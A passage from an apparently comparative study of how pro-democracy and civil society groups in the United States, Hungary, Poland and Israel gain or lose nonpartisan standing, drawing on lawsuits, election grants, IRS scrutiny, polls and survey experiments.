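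The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920 and made up of a charity and a 501(c)(4), stayed out of elections for most of its history. After Trump's first victory, its membership more than quadrupled. It planned to spend over $25 million on the 2018 elections, and some of its advertising in Georgia looked much like a campaign ad for Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor. Ira Glasser, who led the ACLU until 2001, was among those who objected that it was becoming a progressive political group.

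In 2024 the ACLU represented the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights lobby, at the Supreme Court. The NRA alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed banks and insurers to drop it because of its views. The court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment. The ACLU disagreed with the NRA about guns, and the regulator had served a Democratic governor. A few months earlier the ACLU had also argued that a gag order on Trump in one of his criminal cases was too broad. These cases are better evidence of an even standard than any list of staff members, because the ACLU was helping people whom many of its donors detested. The other side also benefited from the NRA ruling when law firms that Trump punished in 2025 for their clients and past work relied on it in court.

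The Society for the Rule of Law is led by conservative lawyers who oppose Trump, including George Conway and J. Michael Luttig, a retired judge appointed by the first President Bush. Critics cannot say that they began as Democrats. But Luttig endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, and Conway sought the Democratic nomination for a New York seat in Congress in 2026. Although both acted as individuals and can say that Trump left them no choice, a Trump voter could still conclude that the society's founders had changed sides.

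### Mark Zuckerberg's grants to election offices

The Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a charity in Chicago, trains local election officials. Its founders had worked together at an institute that trained progressive organizers. Few people outside election offices had heard of CTCL before 2020.

The pandemic forced election offices to buy protective equipment, find new poll workers and process far more postal votes than usual. Congress gave them $400 million, much less than election experts thought they needed. In July 2020 CTCL awarded $6.3 million to the five largest cities in Wisconsin, all of which lean Democratic. It did not invite every local election office in the country to apply until September, when Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and his wife Priscilla Chan donated $250 million. The couple added $100 million in October, and CTCL eventually made grants to about 2,500 offices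 in 49 states.

Any election office could get a grant of at least $5,000, but the larger sums went disproportionately to Democratic areas. Part of the difference arose because cities tend to be Democratic and have more voters to serve. Democratic counties were also more likely to apply. As with the count of violations in the Party A and Party B example, a uniform rule produced a lopsided result. The early grants in Wisconsin, however, made it much harder to argue that the rule had been the same for everyone from the start.

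In *Did Private Election Administration Funding Advantage Democrats in 2020?* (2024), Apoorva Lal and Daniel Thompson tested whether the money helped Democrats. The offices that got the most money were already in Democratic places, so Lal and Thompson compared counties that received grants with counties that had the same average turnout and presidential results before 2020. Their estimates of the effect on the Democratic share of the vote ranged from 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points, and those for turnout from slightly below zero to 0.13 points. The data ruled out a gain for Democrats of more than 0.58 points.

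Lal and Thompson conclude that the grants' effect was probably too small to have changed who became president. The top of their range could matter in a state like Georgia, which Biden won by about a quarter of a point. But he would have had to lose at least two other states as well to fall short of an Electoral College majority.

By the time this study appeared, CTCL had failed to convince Republicans that its grants were nonpartisan. A federal judge had declined to block the Wisconsin grants before the election. After Trump's defeat, conservatives began to call the money "Zuckerbucks," and critics focused on Green Bay. An adviser from one of CTCL's partner organizations had become closely involved in planning the election there, and he had earlier worked for Democratic candidates. Arizona, Florida and Georgia restricted private election funding in 2021, and by 2024 more than two dozen states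 had done so. In Wisconsin the Democratic governor vetoed a ban, so Republican legislators put a constitutional amendment to the voters, who approved it in April 2024 with about 54 percent. The Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties, had dismissed a complaint about the grants in 2022, but that did little to slow the bans.

Zuckerberg also decided not to make a similar donation in 2024. In August he wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that analyses he had seen showed no partisan advantage, but that some people didn't believe them. He said he wanted to avoid even appearing to play a role.

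Critics argued that election offices exercise public power, so a billionaire should not decide which of them can afford more staff. This argument did not depend on whether the money had changed any votes. Democrats can test their own view by imagining that Elon Musk had paid for the polling stations. In 2022, Pennsylvania's Republican legislature and Democratic governor banned private grants and addressed the need for funding by setting aside $45 million a year of state money for county election offices.

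CTCL lost its nonpartisan standing mainly among Republican legislators and voters. Many election officials still valued its help, and it launched another grant program in 2022, but laws in much of the country now prevented officials from accepting its money.

### The researchers who tracked false claims

The Election Integrity Partnership ran into similar trouble, although it did not give out money. The Stanford Internet Observatory formed it in July 2020 with researchers at the University of Washington, the research company Graphika and a laboratory of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Its analysts, many of them students, looked for false claims about how to vote or whether the count was honest. They recorded each case in a "ticket," traced how the claim spread and sometimes reported it to a social media company.

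In *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership described 639 tickets containing about 4,800 links. The companies acted on 35 percent of the links it reported, usually by adding a warning label. The most prominent repeat spreaders of false claims were on the right, including Trump and members of his family. This imbalance does not prove bias, because the claim that the election had been stolen came from Trump's side. Renault, Mosleh and Rand later found a similar imbalance on Community Notes.

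The critics' best argument was about the government's role. The idea for the partnership came partly from Stanford students interning at CISA, the federal agency responsible for securing election systems, and officials could pass on reports of false claims to the analysts. The analysts then told private companies about posts by American citizens, including elected politicians and people making jokes. The companies were free to ignore the analysts' reports, and usually did. But a company that fears new regulation might pay more attention to a request if it knows officials are involved. Trump's own administration was in office in 2020, so a plot against him is unlikely, but that does not remove the objection.

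Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in 2022, accusing it of pushing companies to remove posts, and described the partnership as part of the scheme. In early 2023 critics claimed that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets. It had counted 22 million tweets about false stories but flagged only a few thousand of them. In April Jordan's committee subpoenaed Stanford, and in May a legal group led by Stephen Miller, a former Trump adviser, brought a class action against the researchers and their universities. In July a federal judge ordered officials to stop working with the partnership, but an appeals court soon removed that part of his order.

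Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers. Alex Stamos, the observatory's founding director, left in late 2023, and Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that the university was winding down the observatory. Stanford denied this and said work on child safety would continue, but the partnership had already announced it would not study the 2024 election. Less than two weeks after the report, the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the states' case because they and the other plaintiffs had not shown that the government had likely caused their injuries.

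The researchers' opponents had lost the case but still got most of what they wanted. No court had found that the partnership broke the law, and many other academics still trusted it. Its host university's support mattered most, because a university can decide that a project costs too much to defend even if it believes in the research. The University of Washington was willing to continue, and its team studied rumors about the 2024 election on its own. In April 2025, with Trump back in office, the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants for research on misinformation.

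### Federal pressure in 2025 and 2026

CTCL and the partnership lost standing over their own actions. Since 2025 the federal government has also targeted groups over whom it suspects them of funding or supporting. In spring 2025 Trump suggested that Harvard should lose its tax exemption. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September, Trump designated "Antifa," a loose left-wing movement, as a domestic terrorist organization and issued a memorandum, NSPM-7, directing the IRS and other agencies to investigate the funding of political violence. In December Pam Bondi, then attorney general, ordered law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists." Democratic senators set out this history in a letter of 2 September 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They object that the directives treat opinions, such as opposition to capitalism and certain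 views on migration and gender, as signs of terrorism.

The administration's starting point is reasonable. Kirk was murdered, and a charity that finances violence has no right to a tax exemption. The senators concede that under existing law a group can lose its exemption for unlawful activity. Conservatives also remember 2013, when the IRS admitted giving extra scrutiny to conservative groups that had applied for exemption. If that was wrong, so is targeting groups on the left for their politics. So it matters whether investigators start from evidence of a crime or from a list of opponents.

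Some of the reporting suggests that officials had a list of groups to target. In August Franey reported in the New York Post that people close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" for stripping non-compliant groups of their tax exemption. The possible targets included George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group. According to the senators, the Post also reported that officials wanted much of the crackdown finished before the midterms. Federal law makes it a crime for senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

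Revoking an exemption can take years, and the tax might do little harm. Franey cites the Post's estimate that the SPLC would have owed only about $354,000 for 2024, compared with $163.6 million for the Soros network. A smaller group has more to fear from legal bills and lost donations than from the tax.

The IRS's chief, Frank Bisignano, had assured Congress that he was committed "100 percent" to avoiding political targeting. Two House Democrats, Doggett and Sewell (2026), reminded him of this in a letter and cited criticism of the plan from the libertarian Cato Institute, which is not an ally of Soros. Scrutiny of tax exemptions is not inherently partisan, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* notes that members of both parties had earlier pressed the IRS to examine non-profit hospitals. But Jason Smith, the Republican who chairs the House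 tax committee, has also asked it to investigate groups he accuses of funding terrorism or political violence.

On 17 November the New York Times reported on an internal IRS memo. As quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), the newspaper found that the agency had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown, but the pages it saw did not name the targets. *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026), published by the left-wing site Truthout, adds that IRS officials examined the finances, including Venmo payments, of people who had protested outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in New Jersey, and looked at organizations that the administration believed were funding the protests. Without the targets' names, outsiders can't tell whether the four investigations are related to violence.

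The SPLC's case has gone furthest in public. The Alabama-based organization tracks extremist groups and has long angered conservatives by listing some Christian and anti-immigration organizations as hate groups. Prosecutors accuse it of telling donors and banks that it was dismantling extremist groups while it secretly paid informants inside them (CBS News, *U.S. indicts former SPLC executive in alleged fraud scheme*). In June, the SPLC complained that prosecutors had given journalists an unsigned copy of a new indictment (CBS News, *Southern Poverty Law Center asks judge to weigh sanctions against DOJ*). In August, a judge let the 11-count indictment go forward, which is not a finding of guilt (Knowles, 2026, *Federal judge rejects SPLC bid to dismiss DOJ criminal case*).

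As with Kijowski's prosecution in Poland, the prosecutors answer to a government that the accused has criticized. The charge still matters because it concerns donors' trust. Someone who gave money to fight the Ku Klux Klan might have wanted to know that some of it could go to Klan members, even though police forces routinely pay informants.

Protect Democracy responded mostly by asking for documents. Its *Demanding transparency on the administration's nonprofit "enemies" lists* describes records requests to federal agencies in October 2025 about the new directives. When the government did not produce the records, Protect Democracy sued in November for the lists of organizations the government was reportedly targeting (Protect Democracy, 2025). It sued again in April 2026 over how the IRS was carrying out the directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy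 Project v. Internal Revenue Service*. American Oversight's *Lawsuit Seeks Records on White House's Potential IRS Weaponization* says the group also wanted to know whether the White House had tried to steer the agency toward political opponents. Franey wrote that Protect Democracy had accused the administration of illegally weaponizing the tax code, but these suits asked only for records.

That was a sensible choice for a group that wants to look nonpartisan, since a conservative can support publishing a government list of charities without caring who is on it. Protect Democracy's website also offers a toolkit for non-profits under government investigation, which a conservative charity could use if a Democratic committee or administration investigated it.

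### What the groups said after the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Trump remains president, so the turnover is only partial, but American groups will then face a Congress run by people many of their supporters voted for.

Their first reactions differed. Waldman wrote that "Democrats did not earn a mandate. They got an opportunity." He added that voters had seen neither party as better on corruption. In *The midterm repudiation wasn’t an accident*, published in Protect Democracy's newsletter, Carpenter (2026) told readers "We won the night" and said the incoming majority had a mandate for "total accountability."

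Amanda Carpenter, an editor at Protect Democracy, used to work for the Republican senators Jim DeMint and Ted Cruz. She is the sort of person the group means when it says that its staff includes conservatives. The 501(c)(4) holds the copyright to her article, which carries a note that the views are her own. Her "we" can be read as a broad coalition that includes Republicans, but a Republican who had just lost a seat would probably not read it that way. Although the group had hired people from both parties, it still sounded as though it had won an election along with the Democrats.

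Pro-democracy groups struggle to appear nonpartisan partly because the Democratic Party now uses their language. In Democracy Docket's *The Democracy Election* (2026), Marc Elias, a leading lawyer for the Democrats, cites exit polls in which 47 percent of Democratic voters and 33 percent of all voters named the state of democracy as their top issue. When a party's voters care this much about threats to democracy, a charity that warns about them can sound like a campaign advertisement, even if it has given the same warnings for years.

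The groups also claimed credit for an election that went smoothly. Potter (2026) argues in *More Work Ahead After a Historic Election* that court victories and large winning margins together produced results the administration could not challenge. Trevor Potter, a Republican and former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, founded the Campaign Legal Center, which brought some of the cases. The summary above his article, in *Following a Historic Election, How Can We Strengthen Our Democracy?*, makes the stronger claim that the threat of election subversion is over "thanks to the work of Campaign Legal Center."

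Carpenter compares the outcome to the Y2K computer problem, when people prevented a disaster and others then concluded that there had never been any danger. She may be right, but the outcome would have looked the same if the danger had been exaggerated. Trump accepted the results at first, though Waldman says he later began to claim fraud again, and nobody knows what he would have done after a close defeat. The court rulings are firmer evidence, because judges examined particular orders and demands, and a Republican who distrusts the Campaign Legal Center can read their decisions. Potter notes that even the Supreme Court, which he does not consider a friend of voters, repeatedly blocked the administration.

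Some activists are already preparing to put pressure on the winners. In *What We Ask of a Democratic Congress*, Nakagawa (2026) calls for public demands on them and a way to track whether they keep their promises. But he calls the Democrats "our side" and wants them to use their powers against the administration more boldly, much as the Polish judges' associations wanted Bodnar to go further.

A Republican would learn more from how these groups respond if a Democratic committee demands a conservative charity's donor list or subpoenas researchers whose findings it dislikes. Waldman's proposed ban on gerrymandering is another test, because Democrats would lose seats in states such as Illinois, and from January the Brennan Center will be asking a Democratic Congress to pass it.

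## Surveys of trust in civil groups and protest movements

A pollster could measure a specific group's nonpartisan standing directly by asking people whether the group would make the same judgment if the other party governed. Pollsters in Hungary, Poland and Israel have mostly asked instead whether civil groups should criticize the government, whether people support a movement, and which kinds of protest they accept. The answers are only indirect evidence of nonpartisan standing.

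### Hungary: more support for charity than for criticism

In November 2017, after the first law on foreign-funded groups had passed, Hungarians still thought highly of civil organizations, according to a poll analyzed in Mikecz (2020), *Die Öffentliche Meinung und diskursive Gelegenheitsstrukturen für ungarische NGOs* ("Public Opinion and Discursive Opportunity Structures for Hungarian NGOs"). They recognized these groups' charitable role more than their political one, which left watchdog groups less room than charities. They also favored stricter control of civil organizations, especially those with foreign money. Fidesz supporters were more likely to want more control of foreign-funded groups, and people with higher incomes were more likely to want more control of civil groups in general. Fidesz had itself made the argument about foreign money, but a single poll can't show whether the government's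 campaign had persuaded its voters or they had always thought so.

Three later polls come from Political Capital, one of the six groups behind the 2026 election report, and Civilizáció, the coalition of civil organizations. Both had an interest in a favorable result, but they published their questions. Political Capital's *Civil szervezetek társadalmi megítélése* (2020) ("How Society Sees Civil Organizations") surveyed 1,200 adults face to face in November and December 2019. Only 30 percent could name a national civil organization. When asked for just one, 86 people named the Red Cross, 33 named TASZ, 18 named the pro-government CÖF and 12 named the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. Even after five years of attacks on the watchdogs in pro-government media, most Hungarians did not think of them first.

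The interviewers also read out the names of 11 real organizations and asked whether each was "civil." For TASZ, 48 percent said yes and 35 percent no. For the Helsinki Committee, 37 percent said yes and 46 percent no. Fidesz sympathizers were no more likely than opposition sympathizers to say that these two groups were not civil. This is weak evidence against the idea that the government had destroyed the groups' reputation with its own voters, because many people were probably guessing from the names. The Red Cross scored about as low as the Helsinki Committee, and the five top-ranked organizations all had "foundation" or "association" in their names. Someone could also call TASZ civil and still think it was working against Fidesz.

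A better question asked people to choose between two statements: that it is important for civil organizations to draw attention to the failings of the state and the government, or that criticizing them is not these organizations' job. In 2019, 65 percent of all respondents and 60 percent of Fidesz sympathizers chose the first. Political Capital and Civilisation Coalition's *Civic Poll 2023* (2023) reports that the figures were 70 and 53 percent in September 2023. Political Capital's *Civil szervezetek társadalmi megítélése* (2025), which uses a survey of 1,000 adults, reports that they were 69 and 47 percent by November 2025, and 85 percent among voters of Tisza, then in opposition.

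The government may have gradually turned its voters against watchdogs, but the 2025 survey was done by phone and online rather than face to face, and Tisza had become a major party since the previous survey. If the Fidesz voters who left for Tisza were those most open to criticism of the government, the figure for those who stayed would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

The 2025 answers also show that Fidesz voters mainly distrusted civil groups' political activity. They rated helping people in need as highly as Tisza voters did, and were just as likely to have supported a civil group. More of them said that a civil group had recently helped them or someone they knew (20 percent, compared with 13 percent of Tisza voters). But only 21 percent of Fidesz voters thought it important for civil groups to force change by more radical means such as strikes, blockades or civil disobedience,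 compared with 66 percent of Tisza voters.

All these surveys were done before April 2026, while Fidesz was still in power. OSW (2026) reports that public support for the new government has stayed high. If Political Capital repeats its question, the answers will show whether Tisza's voters still want civil groups to point out the government's failings now that their party is in power.

### How wording changes the result

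In May 2025, while parliament was considering the bill on the transparency of public life, Századvég, a research institute close to the Fidesz government, phoned 1,000 adults. It found that 62 percent had a negative opinion of foreign-funded political organizations and activists, and 24 percent had a positive one. A few weeks later the IDEA Institute surveyed 1,500 people online. Only a quarter agreed that the Sovereignty Protection Office should be able to recommend foreign-funded organizations for a government list, according to Telex's *Nearly two-thirds of population believes Hungary would no longer be democracy* (2025).

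Both results can be right, since a person may dislike foreign money in politics and still not want the government to keep a list of those who take it. But each pollster's questions suited one side. Századvég also asked whether a foreign country has the right to pay Hungarian journalists to attack and discredit the government, and few people anywhere would say yes. Opponents of the bill could quote IDEA and supporters Századvég, but neither poll showed what Hungarians thought of Transparency International or TASZ.

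In IDEA's breakdown by party, 78 percent of Fidesz voters supported the list, compared with only 25 percent of voters for Mi Hazánk, a party to the right of Fidesz. Support therefore depended more on loyalty to the governing party than on being right-wing. Some Fidesz voters might still have listened to the watchdogs, since 32 percent thought the bill had reasonable aims but would do more harm than good, and 17 percent agreed that its real purpose was to silence critics.

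An earlier Századvég phone poll, reported in Daily News Hungary's *Majority of Hungarians distrustful of foreign-backed NGOs*, found that 56 percent trusted Hungarian civil groups and 29 percent trusted foreign-backed ones. Trust in the foreign-backed groups was 61 percent on the left and 13 percent on the right. In another Századvég poll, also reported by Daily News Hungary, 61 percent wanted to ban "pro-migration" organizations. The groups' opponents gave them that name, and people might have answered differently if asked about organizations that give refugees legal aid.

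### Poland: one movement by name

CBOS, a Polish public opinion institute, asked Poles about the Committee for the Defence of Democracy (KOD) by name in January and June 2016. In January, 46 percent said they generally supported KOD's actions and 32 percent said they did not. By June, support had fallen to 40 percent and opposition had risen to 39 percent, according to CBOS's *Analiza motywów zwolenników i przeciwników obecnej władzy* (2016) ("Motives of Supporters and Opponents of the Current Authorities"). The samples were 1,063 people in January (CBOS 2016) and 1,002 in June, so the six-point fall in support is unlikely to be due to chance.

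KOD started losing support at least six months before January 2017, when the press first reported on Mateusz Kijowski's invoices, the scandal usually blamed for the decline. The scandal may still have added to the decline. CBOS gave no party breakdown for January, so it isn't clear which parties' supporters had changed their minds.

In June, KOD had the support of 69 percent of Civic Platform (PO) voters, 76 percent of voters for Nowoczesna, a newer liberal party, and 16 percent of PiS voters. *Społeczna aprobata i dezaprobata partii i ruchów politycznych* (2016) ("Public Approval and Disapproval of Parties and Political Movements") reports another CBOS survey, in which 1,100 people in May rated KOD and eight parties on a scale from −3 (strong dislike) to +3 (strong liking). PiS voters disliked KOD about as much as they disliked Nowoczesna and PO, with average ratings of −1.68 for KOD, −1.72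 for Nowoczesna and −1.83 for PO. They had a milder dislike of the agrarian party PSL, which had governed with PO, and gave it −0.68.

PiS voters thus felt almost the same about KOD as about the two parties whose politicians marched with it. This is the clearest polling evidence from any of the four countries that a pro-democracy group lacked nonpartisan standing with a particular audience. It is not conclusive, because the poll listed KOD among parties, which may have encouraged people to judge it as one. Disliking KOD did not always mean rejecting its actions. In May, 8 percent of PiS voters liked KOD, but in June twice that share supported its actions, although different samples may explain part of the gap.

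CBOS still measures trust in public institutions, but the 14 it asked 967 people about in February 2026 included no civil groups. Kujawski (2026), in *Zaufanie społeczne* ("Social Trust"), reports that 37 percent trusted the courts and 21 percent the Constitutional Tribunal. The closest to a civil group was the ombudsman, a state official who takes up citizens' complaints against the authorities, whom 58 percent trusted and 16 percent distrusted.

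Adam Bodnar, Poland's ombudsman from 2015 to 2021, often opposed PiS over the courts. Trust in his office was 63 percent in January 2016, 54 percent in 2018 and 64 percent in 2020. A public critic of the government could evidently keep the trust of most Poles. But trust in nearly every institution was high in 2020, and about a quarter of people had no opinion of the ombudsman. The figures also do not separate PiS voters from other Poles.

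Feliksiak (2026), in *Aktywność w organizacjach obywatelskich* ("Activity in Civic Organizations"), reports that 42 percent of Poles take part in the work of civic organizations, most often charities for adults in need. This figure measures participation and does not show what Poles think of Free Courts or the Helsinki Foundation.

### Israel: who protested, and what each camp accepted

The Israel Democracy Institute opposed the government's judicial plan, but the plan's supporters can find some of their best evidence about the protesters in its surveys. *Israeli Voice Index January 2023* (Hermann and Anabi 2023) reports a survey of 718 people conducted three weeks after Yariv Levin announced the plan. Among Jewish respondents, 46 percent on the left said they had already joined a protest activity, which could include signing a petition, compared with 18 percent in the center and 6 percent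 on the right. Twenty-seven percent of secular Jews said they had taken part, compared with 4 percent of the national religious and none of the ultra-Orthodox.

On 13 July, shortly before the vote on the reasonableness law, the institute surveyed another 613 people. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey* (2023) shows that overall participation had reached 23 percent. A large majority of the Jewish left and about a third of the center had now taken part, but participation had hardly grown on the right.

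The movement's demand had more support on the right than the movement itself did. In July, Likud voters split evenly, 43 percent to 43 percent, on whether to continue with the plan or shelve it and work with the opposition on national unity. Some may have chosen the second option only because it mentioned unity. Still, the protesters could hope that many Netanyahu voters would listen to them.

The same survey asked which actions were legitimate in a public protest against the government "on an issue of paramount national importance." The table gives the percentage of Jewish respondents in each camp who considered each action legitimate.

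| Action | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating outside the homes of elected officials | 97 | 79 | 59 |
| Blocking roads for a few hours | 83 | 53 | 18 |
| Blocking access to Ben-Gurion Airport | 69 | 31 | 8 |
| Not reporting for reserve duty | 65 | 28 | 9 |

The important gap for a movement that wants people on the right to listen is between the first row and the others. Most people on the right accepted demonstrations even outside a politician's home, and in January 88 percent of them had accepted demonstrations in general. Fewer than one in five accepted blocking a road. A Likud voter who wanted the plan shelved could agree with the protesters' aim and still be angry that they had made her late for work. About two hundred groups made up the movement, and a blockade by one of them probably affected how she saw the rest.

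Organizers could easily have missed this because their own supporters were moving the other way. Between January and July, the share of people who accepted blocking roads rose from 61 to 83 percent on the left and from 43.5 to 53 percent in the center, but fell from 26 to 18 percent on the right. Acceptance of refusing reserve duty rose from 37 to 65 percent on the left and stayed below 10 percent on the right. The January survey asked whether actions were "allowed or forbidden," not whether they were legitimate, and the figures for each camp come from fewer respondents than the totals. But the changes on the left are too large for these limitations to matter much.

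The disruptive tactics may still have been the right choice. Yoav Gallant, a right-wing minister, called for a halt because the conflict was harming the army, and the reservists' protest was part of that conflict. People on the right considered that protest among the least legitimate tactics, but it may have done the most to persuade him. A movement that wants to force a government to change course may reasonably accept this loss of legitimacy, but one that mainly wants the government's voters to believe its warnings would do better to keep to demonstrations.

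The question was about protests in general, so a person's answer should not depend on who is protesting. If Netanyahu's supporters block roads to protest against Eisenkot, asking the question again would show how much each camp's answer was based on principle.

### Hostility that came before the protests

People may dislike a group because of what it does or because they associate it with a side they already disliked. Noam Gidron, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has studied the second kind of dislike. In Cousin's January 2026 interview, *On democratic backsliding in Israel*, he describes how he and his colleagues used surveys going back to 1992 to compare how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the main party of the opposing bloc. The gap widened in the 1990s, narrowed somewhat in the 2000s and grew steadily after Netanyahu returned to office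 in 2009. It was widest at the 2022 election, before Levin announced his plan and the marches against it began. It has stayed close to that level since, even after the attack of 7 October 2023.

Gidron and three other researchers also surveyed the same people twice. In early January 2023, without knowing that the judicial overhaul was coming, they asked about feelings toward Netanyahu and the parties. In April they asked about the overhaul. Among coalition voters, attachment to Netanyahu and dislike of the opposition parties best predicted support for it. A belief that nothing should constrain the majority also predicted support, but a populist view of politics was a much weaker predictor.

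If feelings about the parties shaped opinions of a legal reform this strongly, they very likely shaped opinions of the people marching against it. Many Likud voters would have given a poor rating even to a protest group that started in 2023 and behaved perfectly. The hostility persisted after October 2023, which also suggests that Brothers in Arms should not have expected its relief work to win over the right. These are inferences, because Gidron measured feelings about parties, not civil groups, and his results don't show how much of a group's rating comes from the general political climate.

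The CBOS ratings of KOD suggest a way to test whether a watchdog group has a reputation separate from the opposition's. If a governing party's voters dislike the group just as much as they dislike the opposition, its conduct has probably earned it no separate reputation with them. If they dislike it clearly less, as PiS voters did PSL, they already distinguish the two, and the group can build on that. A pollster would only need to add the Polish Helsinki Foundation or the Movement for Quality Government to a list of parties, and repeat the survey after a change of government.

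### Claims that rest on impression

Without such polls, many statements about lost credibility are judgments by journalists, politicians or the groups themselves. One example is the claim that KOD collapsed because of its founder's invoices. CBOS's figures show a decline before the scandal, but they stop in June 2016. Another is the claim that the Facebook advertisements damaged Akcja Demokracja. PiS voters plausibly trust the group less, but they may have distrusted it just as much since July 2017. The view that protest leaders hurt the Headquarters' reputation by joining the Democrats comes from the party and its critics. In July 2023, 18 percent of the Jewish right said they would vote for a party led by the protest leaders or would consider it, and many of them may not have minded the move into politics.

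In the United States, the evidence that the Center for Tech and Civic Life lost its standing with Republicans is mostly the bans that legislators passed and Zuckerberg's decision to stop donating. Wisconsin's referendum came closest to measuring public opinion of the center, but voters were deciding whether private money should pay for elections, and even someone who fully trusted the center could have opposed private funding. Exit polls from the 2026 midterms show how many voters worried about the state of democracy, but not whether those voters trusted the organizations that warn about it.

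## Experiments on how citizens judge watchdog groups

Polls can show that Fidesz voters distrusted foreign-funded groups, but not whether the funding caused the distrust. Voters who had heard a lot about foreign money may have disliked the groups anyway. A survey experiment can test whether the funding matters. Researchers write versions of a short text that differ in one detail, such as who funds a group, and randomly assign each person one version to read. With enough people, the readers of each version will be alike on average in age, education and politics, so any clear difference in their answers is probably due to that detail.

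Researchers can randomly assign only things they can change. They can't make someone right-wing or make someone trust the government, so comparisons between left-wing and right-wing voters still have the weaknesses of an ordinary poll.

### How much foreign money matters

Efrat and Yair surveyed 2,613 Israelis online from 3 to 8 January 2023. Yariv Levin announced his plan for the courts on the second day of the survey, so nearly all the protests came later. Each person read one of six short texts, which named three real Israeli organizations, all liberal or all conservative, and ended with a sentence about who funded many such groups. The funder was either foreign private donors or Israeli citizens in the conservative texts, and the liberal texts added two other possibilities, European governments and the US government. The researchers left foreign governments out of the conservative texts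 because those governments mostly fund liberal groups, and they did not want to tell people anything false.

The respondents then said how far they agreed with eight statements. Four were criticisms: that the groups promote foreign interests, that they have too much influence, that their efforts to shape policy are undemocratic because nobody elected them, and that they claim to be nonpolitical but are tied to parties on the left (or, for conservative groups, the right). These cover three of the four charges governments usually make, all except elitism. The other four statements proposed restrictions, such as banning foreign donations or keeping the groups out of parliamentary committees. Efrat and Yair turned the answers into two scores from 0 to 1, one for negative perceptions and one for support for restrictions.

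Foreign funding raised the negative score from 0.48 to 0.54, but this difference probably overstates its effect. Respondents on average rated liberal groups worse, and three of the four texts that mentioned foreign money were about liberal groups, compared with one of the two that mentioned Israeli donors. Once Efrat and Yair took the groups' ideology into account, foreign money added only about 0.03 for conservative groups and 0.04 for liberal ones. Among liberal groups, it made no difference whether the money came from European governments, the US government or private donors, although Israel's foreign-funding laws single out money from foreign states.

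Support for restrictions was 0.61 whether the money was foreign or Israeli. Efrat and Yair suggest that people may have been acting on democratic principle, or may have realized that such groups have little power. But 0.61 is above the middle of the scale, so the average respondent leaned toward restricting even groups funded by Israeli donations. The score may be high partly because one of the four proposals was to make the groups more transparent, which even their supporters might favor.

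Efrat and Yair thought Israel was a likely place to find hostility to foreign-funded groups, because Israelis often reject foreign criticism. They found little, and suggest that people in other countries may be similarly unconcerned, but say future studies should check this. *When civil society repression looks like ordinary administration* (Kalin, 2026) reports experiments that partly test this. Between January and June 2026, Kalin surveyed about 5,200 people in Türkiye, Hungary and Slovakia. Respondents read a news story in which their government introduced new rules for civil groups, including disclosure of funding, limits on public activities and penalties. The rules applied either to all civil groups or only to foreign-funded ones, and the government justified them on grounds of either transparency or national security.

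Aiming the rules at foreign-funded groups did not significantly increase support for the rules or make them seem less repressive in any of the three countries. The national security argument did not help either, and if anything, people who read it were more inclined to see the rules as repressive. Kalin gives the direction of these results but not their size, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

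Türkiye was an exception in that people who read that the rules covered only foreign-funded groups thought the rules less likely to affect ordinary citizens' freedoms, though just as repressive. Kalin's explanation is that people can recognize repression and still think it is somebody else's problem. He warns against generalizing from one country, but if he is right, a foreign-funding law could isolate a watchdog group without making people think worse of it.

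A difference in design may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 2017 Hungarian poll, in which people wanted stricter control of civil groups, especially those with foreign money. People in the poll were asked about both foreign-funded groups and other civil groups, so they could compare them, while each of Kalin's respondents read about only one set of rules. Fidesz constantly made that comparison for its voters, so the poll may be closer to what they heard in everyday life.

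Governments can also pressure groups without persuading anyone. Slovakia's Constitutional Court declared a law on reporting by civil groups unconstitutional in December 2025, and the disputed rules lapsed in February 2026. Two weeks later the government announced a large audit of such groups under its existing powers. Kalin points out that a government can defend each inspection as routine. He tested only reactions to openly announced new rules, so his experiments don't show how people would react to an audit.

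### Whose side the group is on

In Efrat and Yair's experiment, a group's ideology affected how people judged it much more than its money did. The table compares people who placed themselves on the left with those who placed themselves on the right. A higher number means a more negative view or more support for restrictions. The figures for restrictions are calculated from their regression results.

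| Respondents | Negative view of liberal groups | Negative view of conservative groups | Restrict liberal groups | Restrict conservative groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Right | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

People on each side viewed the other side's groups more negatively, by 0.15 on the left and 0.18 on the right. These effects were about four times as large as the negative effect of foreign money on views of liberal groups. Ideology also affected what people wanted the state to do, but foreign money did not. Efrat and Yair attribute this to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence or sources by whether they suit one's existing loyalties.

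The most damaging charge against a group is therefore that it belongs to the other side. Right-wing respondents were more likely to say that liberal groups were tied to parties than that conservative groups were, and left-wing respondents did the reverse. The texts had not mentioned party ties or quoted any politician attacking the groups. Respondents inferred the ties from the groups' ideology. This fits Stefánia Kapronczay's view that "political activists" was the important part of Orbán's phrase "paid political activists."

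A government may still gain by talking about foreign money, because outside an experiment people can often infer from the label "foreign-funded" which side a group is on. Israel's 2016 law applied mostly to liberal groups, so an Israeli who hears the label can guess that the group is liberal. Efrat and Yair separated funding from ideology by telling some people that conservative groups had foreign donors and others that liberal groups were funded with Israeli money.

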